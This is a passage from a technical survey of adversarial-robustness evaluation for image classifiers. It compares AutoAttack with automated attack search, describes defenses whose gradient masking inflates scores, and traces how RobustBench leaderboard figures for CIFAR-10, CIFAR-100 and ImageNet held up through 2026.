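| Model | Radius | AutoAttack (%) | Search (%) | Difference (points) |
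|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 8/255 | 59.53 | 59.51 | 0.02 |
| Wu and colleagues | 8/255 | 60.04 | 60.01 | 0.03 |
| Wu, with image compression and a distorting output layer | 8/255 | 60.72 | 60.04 | 0.68 |
| Wu, with random rotation | 8/255 | 49.53 | 41.99 | 7.54 |
| Feature scattering | 8/255 | 36.74 | 37.11 | −0.37 |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 5.40 | 2.31 | 3.09 |
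| Random input transformations | 4/255 | 22.30 | 12.14 | 10.16 |
| Stutz and colleagues, with rejection | 0.03 | 77.64 | 39.54 | 38.10 |

The gains were largest for defenses that mask gradients, use randomness or reject inputs. The search gained almost nothing against plain adversarially trained networks. It lowered the accuracy of five leading RobustBench entries, all trained with extensions of adversarial training, by at most 0.08 points. A network trained with the recipe of Mądry and colleagues lost 0.09 points at radius 4/255.

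The results for Wu and colleagues' network are especially useful because the underlying classifier is the same with and without random rotation. AutoAttack and the search differ by at most 0.03 points without rotation and by 7.54 points with it, so rotation must have caused AutoAttack's larger error. Rotation also failed as a defense, since it lowered accuracy under the search by 18 points.

The two largest gains in the study came from allowing more attacks or more time per attack. For Stutz and colleagues' detector, using a sequence of eight attacks instead of three lowered accuracy from 39.54% to 26.87%. On another adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network, tested at 4/255, AutoAttack left accuracy at 64.91%. The search lowered it only to 63.56% under the usual time limit, but to 17.70% when each attack had 30 seconds per image. The longer attack took 38 hours, while AutoAttack took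 less than three. A small difference under the usual limit can therefore mean that the search stopped too early.

This leaves some doubt about the leaderboard networks too. Every attack the search found for them was a variation of Auto-PGD, which is already part of AutoAttack. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the available techniques limited the search on these models. The close agreement shows that AutoAttack's settings were good, but is weaker evidence that other kinds of attack would fail.

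### A front end that hides the gradients

Random inputs and jumps are fairly easy to recognize in a network's design. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa found severe gradient masking in a network with neither in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024). They placed a denoising front end, itself a small network, before an ordinary classifier. The front end is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, a direct path from input to output that normally helps gradients flow.

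They froze the classifier's weights and trained the front end on images produced by PGD. The learning rate was tiny, around $10^{-6}$, and training lasted at most one pass through the data. The front end therefore barely changed the images, and clean accuracy stayed the same.

Gradient attacks nevertheless became much weaker. A ResNet-18 with ordinary training had 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD. With the front end, it had 88% under PGD and 75% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks. But an attack that followed the gradient of the classifier alone, as if the front end were absent, reduced accuracy to 0%.

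The full AutoAttack would have exposed this network's weakness, because the Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 1%. Boytsov and colleagues then combined three such networks and chose one at random for each query. The random choice makes the Square Attack's score comparisons unreliable, and accuracy under that attack rose from 1% to 74%. Since the front ends already weakened the gradient attacks, the ensemble was protected against each part of AutoAttack.

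The best ensemble without adversarially trained classifiers kept 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the AutoAttack components, with a margin of error of five points. The leading RobustBench entries that Boytsov and colleagues used for comparison had 66.6%, or 71.1% with extra training data. Under the attack that bypassed the front ends, the ensemble's accuracy fell to 5%. The tests used 500 images, more than enough to establish a drop this large.

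Randomness alone does not defeat AutoAttack. The team also built random ensembles from three adversarially trained architectures without front ends. These ensembles kept 64% to 67% accuracy under ordinary PGD but 29% to 47% under AutoAttack, slightly below the average accuracy of their members when PGD attacked each one separately.

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) proposed a similar design. This defense gives the network several copies of the image at different resolutions, with random noise and colour changes, and combines predictions from several of its layers. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found gradient masking in this defense too.

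### AutoAttack's warning about randomness

AutoAttack checks for randomness in the network. If it finds any, it prints a warning and suggests the version for randomized defenses, but continues the evaluation. Boytsov and colleagues found the warning easy to miss. An evaluator can introduce randomness by accident, for instance by leaving a network in training mode, where some layers switch off random units.

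AutoAttack's version for randomized defenses may still overestimate their robustness. Croce and Hein's 2020 tests of such defenses included an adapted Square Attack, but according to Boytsov and colleagues, this version of the software runs only gradient attacks, which are weaker when gradients are masked. Boytsov and colleagues therefore added the Square Attack themselves, but still overestimated their ensembles' robustness by a wide margin. RobustBench avoids this problem by not accepting randomized models.

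A warning about randomness also won't reveal gradient masking in a deterministic network, so evaluators have to compare the results of the individual attacks to detect it.

### Could plain adversarial training hide the same weakness?

Standard adversarial training changes only a network's weights. The trained network classifies images by the same procedure as an undefended one, with no random choice, detector or extra processing step for an attacker to work around. The attacker only needs to cause a wrong label, and the gradient covers the whole computation. Most of the tricks that defeated the thirteen defenses would therefore not apply. The comparison with and without random rotation supports this reasoning, since AutoAttack's large error appeared only when the rotation was added.

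A deterministic, differentiable design does not guarantee that AutoAttack's estimate is accurate, however, because a network's weights can also mask gradients. Boytsov and colleagues also put their front end before a classifier that had been adversarially trained at 8/255. The result was a single deterministic, differentiable network, and PGD had produced the training images for both parts. AutoAttack's gradient attacks together left accuracy at 82.6%, and adding the Square Attack lowered it to 60.8%. Adversarial images made for the classifier alone reduced the full network's accuracy to 43.6%, so AutoAttack had overestimated its robustness by at least 17 points.

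This network differs from a standard one mainly in how its developers trained it, with most weights frozen and a very small learning rate. An evaluator could have seen a warning sign in its attack results, though not in its general form. The Square Attack succeeded on more than a fifth of all test images after the gradient attacks had failed on them. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the corresponding share was at most 0.24%.

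Boytsov and colleagues ran a similar check on three networks with conventional adversarial training and no front end. The networks kept 42%, 53% and 52% accuracy under ordinary PGD, and 53%, 62% and 65% under a version that estimated the gradients from the networks' outputs instead of computing them directly. The networks' true gradients were therefore useful to the attacker, as one would expect if they were not masked. But the comparison favours ordinary PGD, which had 50 steps and five restarts, while the gradient-free attack had only ten steps and one start.

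These results make it unlikely that plain adversarially trained networks have a hidden weakness as large as those in the tailored case studies, but they do not rule out a smaller one. A gradient-free attack can detect masking without measuring its full effect. On the front-end network, for example, the Square Attack exposed the problem but still left accuracy 17 points too high.

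## Whether the 2020 figures survived later attacks

AutoAttack's figures are upper bounds, so any later attack could lower them. As of April 2026, RobustBench, a public leaderboard that collects such results, listed no lower figure for any of the best-known adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks from the 2020 survey. The only figures that fell by whole points were for networks with an extra component.

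### What RobustBench admits

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set three conditions for entry, because they wanted a leaderboard on which one fixed test gives reliable results:

- The network's gradients with respect to the input must not be zero in general. If they are, attackers need gradient-free search, which works less well, or an attack built for the particular defense.
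- The network must always give the same output for the same image. Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy, and robust accuracy itself needs another definition if the predicted label can change from run to run.
- The network must not solve an optimization problem each time it classifies an image, because computing gradients through that process is difficult or very expensive.

They argue that defenses that break these conditions and come without a proof often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. They concede that the conditions may bias the leaderboard. RobustBench is therefore evidence of how well AutoAttack's figures last on networks that suit AutoAttack, but it provides little evidence about defenses in general.

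Developers must publish a paper and share their weights, and the maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. For each network, the leaderboard lists the robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest result from AutoAttack or any other evaluation the maintainers have accepted. The leaderboard ranks networks by their best known robust accuracy.

A further column shows whether AutoAttack's result may be unreliable. The software warns if the Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. Croce and colleagues added this check because the Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points on the k-winners-take-all network.

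### The surviving networks since 2020

The table compares AutoAttack's 2020 results on five CIFAR-10 networks with the best known figures on RobustBench in April 2026. The last column gives lower results from attacks covered in earlier sections.

| Network | AutoAttack, 2020 (%) | Best known on RobustBench, 2026 (%) | Lower result elsewhere (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.04 | 44.04 | 44.03, MultiTargeted |
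| TRADES | 53.08 | 53.08 | 53.05, MultiTargeted |
| Carmon and colleagues | 59.53 | 59.53 | 59.51, automated search |
| Rice and colleagues, early-stopped | 53.42 | 53.42 | – |
| Engstrom and colleagues | 49.25 | 49.25 | – |

The largest difference is 0.03 points (three of the 10,000 test images), and it comes from an attack older than AutoAttack. Only one of the lower results in the table, the one for Carmon's network, is newer than AutoAttack.

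The rest of the leaderboard has changed almost as little. An early version of the RobustBench front page, with papers up to late 2020, lists 44 defended CIFAR-10 networks. In April 2026, 42 of them had the same best known figure. The figure for the k-winners-take-all network had fallen from 18.50% to 7.40%, after the maintainers ran the Square Attack from 30 starting points. The other, for the network from Qin and colleagues, had risen from 52.81% to 52.84%, because the early page used the developers' own result and the later one uses AutoAttack's.

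That last change and the three lower results in the table show that the "best known" column is incomplete. Where a figure is unchanged, the maintainers have not entered a lower one, but somebody may still have found one. For the Mądry network, at least, the differences between the top attacks were tiny. Croce and colleagues noted that the best attack on its public challenge page was 0.03 points ahead of the second-best, which was 0.04 points ahead of the third.

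The stability of the figures is stronger evidence for some networks than for others. Researchers usually try new attacks on the Mądry network and TRADES, so many attacks have failed to lower those two figures by much. Probably fewer people have attacked the Rice and Engstrom networks as hard. Croce and colleagues worry that some attacks may already be overfitted to the Mądry and TRADES networks.

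RobustBench lists no reliability check for the Mądry, TRADES and Engstrom networks, but the 2020 results for the component attacks partly substitute for one. On TRADES and the Engstrom network, the other three attacks added fewer than ten images to those that the targeted DLR attack had broken, far below the 20 that would trigger the warning. On the Mądry network they added 24, so the Square Attack's share could be above or below the threshold.

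The Engstrom ImageNet network had 27.6% accuracy under AutoAttack in 2020, but a copy of RobustBench's model list on Ecosyste.ms gives 29.22%. The difference probably comes from the choice of test images. Croce and Hein used 1,000, while every ImageNet figure on the list is a multiple of 0.02%, which suggests 5,000 images. The newer figure is 4.16 points below the network's published accuracy, compared with 5.78 points for the 2020 figure.

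### Saving computation and finding more adversarial images

A new attack can improve on AutoAttack by needing less computation or by fooling a model on images where AutoAttack fails. Papers often claim both improvements, but only the second lowers the upper bound on the model's robust accuracy.

In 2022, Antoniou and colleagues switched losses halfway through PGD, which mainly saves computation. On the Engstrom CIFAR-10 network, their attack came within about a point of AutoAttack's figure using a small fraction of the computation, but it didn't improve the bound.

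AutoAE was also designed to be efficient. None of the figures in the "best known" column of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards come from AutoAE or the composite attacks of Mao and colleagues. The column is incomplete, so this is only weak evidence that these attacks found nothing new.

Evaluators who shorten AutoAttack to save time get higher accuracy figures. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a version without FAB and with 40 steps per attack instead of 100, and reports accuracies about 0.5 points above RobustBench's. The paper's comparisons among its own models are fair because it tests them all with the same shortened version. But comparing its figures with the leaderboard's would introduce an error larger than any reduction later attacks have achieved on the plain adversarially trained networks listed there.

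The clearest record of adversarial images that AutoAttack missed comes from three papers on large adversarially trained networks, whose developers ran AutoAttack together with MultiTargeted. For 11 of their CIFAR-10 networks, RobustBench lists a lower robust accuracy under this combination than under AutoAttack alone. The differences range from 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points and average about 0.05, or five images in 10,000.

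CIFAR-100 is a harder test of AutoAttack, because AutoAttack's targeted attacks try only nine of the 99 wrong classes. If they miss many adversarial images that the network would assign to the other 90, an attack that chooses its targets better should find them. MALT, a targeted attack that Melamed and colleagues published in 2024, gives the lowest known robust accuracy for two networks on the CIFAR-100 RobustBench leaderboard. It lowered one from 42.67% to 42.66% and the other from 38.83% to 38.77%. Trying only nine classes therefore seems to have made very little difference to AutoAttack's results on these networks. The same may not be true of ImageNet, where AutoAttack leaves out 990 wrong classes.

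These results agree with the automated search by Yao and colleagues, which gained at most 0.08 points on five leading networks in 2021. But both MultiTargeted and the attacks the search selected follow the networks' own gradients, so the agreement is weaker evidence about other kinds of attack.

### Components that raise the AutoAttack score

Some developers add a component to a network that someone else has adversarially trained. These additions have repeatedly raised accuracy under AutoAttack, but attacks adapted to them have then eliminated the whole gain.

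The most prominent case is MeanSparse, a 2024 operation inserted into a trained network to suppress small variations of the internal features around their average values. The idea is that these variations matter little for ordinary images but help an attacker. Suppressing them probably also blocks some of the gradient that attacks rely on.

RobustBench lists results for an adaptive attack on MeanSparse. The attack is Auto-PGD with the smooth backward-pass approximation that Athalye and colleagues had used against thermometer encoding. The table also includes a network with a neural ODE block, a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation. That network's lower figure comes from adding adversarial images made for the base network.

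| Addition | Leaderboard | Base network, best known (%) | With addition, AutoAttack (%) | With addition, best known (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
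| MeanSparse, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm, 0.5 | 84.97 | 87.28 | 84.33 |
| MeanSparse, Swin-L | ImageNet, 4/255 | 59.56 | 62.12 | 58.92 |

(For the last two rows, the base is the listed network with the same architecture and almost the same clean accuracy.)

In all six cases, the addition raised accuracy under AutoAttack by one to five points, and the adaptive attack then brought it below the base network's figure. This leaves no evidence that the additions made the networks more robust. It does not prove that they made the networks less robust, because both accuracy figures are upper bounds and the base networks have not faced the same attacks.

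RobustBench flags the neural ODE entry as potentially unreliable, but not the MeanSparse entries. The Square Attack must therefore have lowered the MeanSparse networks' robust accuracy by at most a further 0.2 points, even though AutoAttack overestimated the robust accuracy of the two CIFAR-10 versions by 2.18 and 3.14 points. For a network with an unusual component, the lack of a flag is weak evidence that AutoAttack's result is accurate.

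Of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks on the April 2026 leaderboard, 16 have a best known robust accuracy below AutoAttack's figure. Eleven of these are the networks tested with MultiTargeted, and they lost at most 0.13 points. Of the other five, the neural ODE network, the two MeanSparse networks, and the k-winners-take-all network lost between 2.18 and 11.10 points. The fifth, MixedNUTS, combines a robust classifier with a second one that has higher clean accuracy, and it lost 0.37 points in an adaptive test by its own developers.

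### The leading networks in 2026

Which network ranks first depends on whether robustness is measured by AutoAttack accuracy or by best known accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 networks from RobustBench with that of ordinary networks, and ranked robustness by AutoAttack alone. A MeanSparse network leads all four leaderboards he examined (CIFAR-10 under each of the two norms, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet) by AutoAttack accuracy, but none of them by best known accuracy.

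The CIFAR-10 leader by best known accuracy is WideResNet-94-16, a very large network trained adversarially with 300 million synthetic images. It classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly, and its AutoAttack accuracy and best known accuracy are both 73.71%. The two figures also match for the next three plain adversarially trained networks, at 71.59%, 71.07% and 70.69%, which used between 50 and 300 million synthetic images. So far, no listed attack has improved on AutoAttack for any of these four networks, but they are newer than the 2020 networks, and other researchers have had less time to attack them.

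The leader combines high clean accuracy with high robustness, a combination that had been claimed for several defenses in the 2020 survey before AutoAttack broke them. It exceeds both figures claimed for feature scattering, for example, but it needed far more data and a larger model.

More training images and bigger networks seem to account for most of the progress. The best CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard that used neither extra nor synthetic images reaches 58.09%. It has the same architecture as the early-stopped network of Rice and colleagues, so better training on the original images has added 4.67 points since 2020. The leader scores another 15.62 points higher with extra images and a bigger network, although the developers of the leading networks also changed other parts of the training.

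The two highest ImageNet figures in the list on Ecosyste.ms are 59.68% and 59.56%, about twice the Engstrom network's. Both belong to Swin-L, a large transformer, rather than a convolutional network of the kind common in 2020. Extra data played little part on ImageNet, since 29 of the 30 networks Bunzel counted used none.

The leaderboards also leave out some recent work. Bunzel found no network newer than 2024 on RobustBench. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports that a transformer trained adversarially on DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion images, beat the previous ImageNet record under AutoAttack by 11.4 points. That would put its accuracy near 71%, but the list on Ecosyste.ms does not include the model, so there is no best known accuracy to compare with that figure.

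### Are AutoAttack's images too easy to detect?

According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of what makes image classifiers behave well, Lorenz and colleagues argued in 2021 that AutoAttack alters images so much that the adversarial examples are easy to detect, and that its results depend on image resolution. If a simple detector would catch these images in practice, a low robust accuracy might exaggerate the danger.

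If a classifier mislabels an image within the radius, the error counts against its robust accuracy, even if another program could have recognized the image as altered.

An attacker facing a detector must also evade it, which AutoAttack does not try to do. A high detection rate on AutoAttack's images therefore does not show that the detector would catch every adversarial image in the threat set. When Tramèr and colleagues included one published detector in the attack's objective, they found images that it missed completely. Anyone relying on detection has to test the classifier and the detector together against an attacker who knows about both.

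The objection is stronger against the choice of threat model. If changes of 8/255 are visible or easily detected, a score at that radius may be a poor measure of robustness against an attacker who must stay unnoticed. Croce and colleagues themselves warn that a good result on RobustBench does not guarantee safety in real use. This limits what the figures mean in practice but does not make them wrong for the stated threat set.

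*Beyond Accuracy* also gives a more practical reason for preferring a milder test. AutoAttack reduced nearly all networks without adversarial training to less than 10% accuracy, which makes it useless for comparing them. The study still used AutoAttack as a check. Only two of its comparisons showed improved robustness under the milder test but not under AutoAttack, and those differences were not statistically significant.

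### How far the figures could still fall

Only a proven lower bound can limit how far later attacks might reduce a robust accuracy figure. For the MNIST network with proven robustness in the 2020 survey, AutoAttack's result was 93.96% and the proven lower bound was 93.32%, so the figure can fall by at most 0.64 points.

The CIFAR-10 leaderboard has one similar case, a five-layer convolutional network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so later attacks can succeed on at most 40 more of the 10,000 test images. Making the proof possible lowered the network's accuracy on clean images to only 44.73%.

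These two cases show that AutoAttack can come very close to the true value, but this result does not carry over to the large CIFAR-10 networks. Both cases involve networks trained for provable robustness, which may also make them easier to attack thoroughly. RobustBench gives no proven lower bound for any of its large CIFAR-10 networks. Computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, even for networks with a single layer. Approximate proofs are available, but Croce and colleagues note that they often understate robustness considerably, especially for networks not trained with the proof in mind.

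For plain adversarially trained networks, any estimate of how far the figures could still fall has to be based on past attacks. Additional gradient attacks have typically lowered AutoAttack's figures by a few hundredths of a point, and by at most 0.13 on RobustBench. More attacks of the same type will probably lower them by no more than a few tenths. A fall of several points would require a weakness that neither the gradient attacks nor the Square Attack can find. The MeanSparse networks had such a weakness and triggered no warning, but attackers knew where to look because a paper had described the operation added to the networks. Plain networks have no added operation to examine, so a weakness in their weights, if one exists, would be harder to find.
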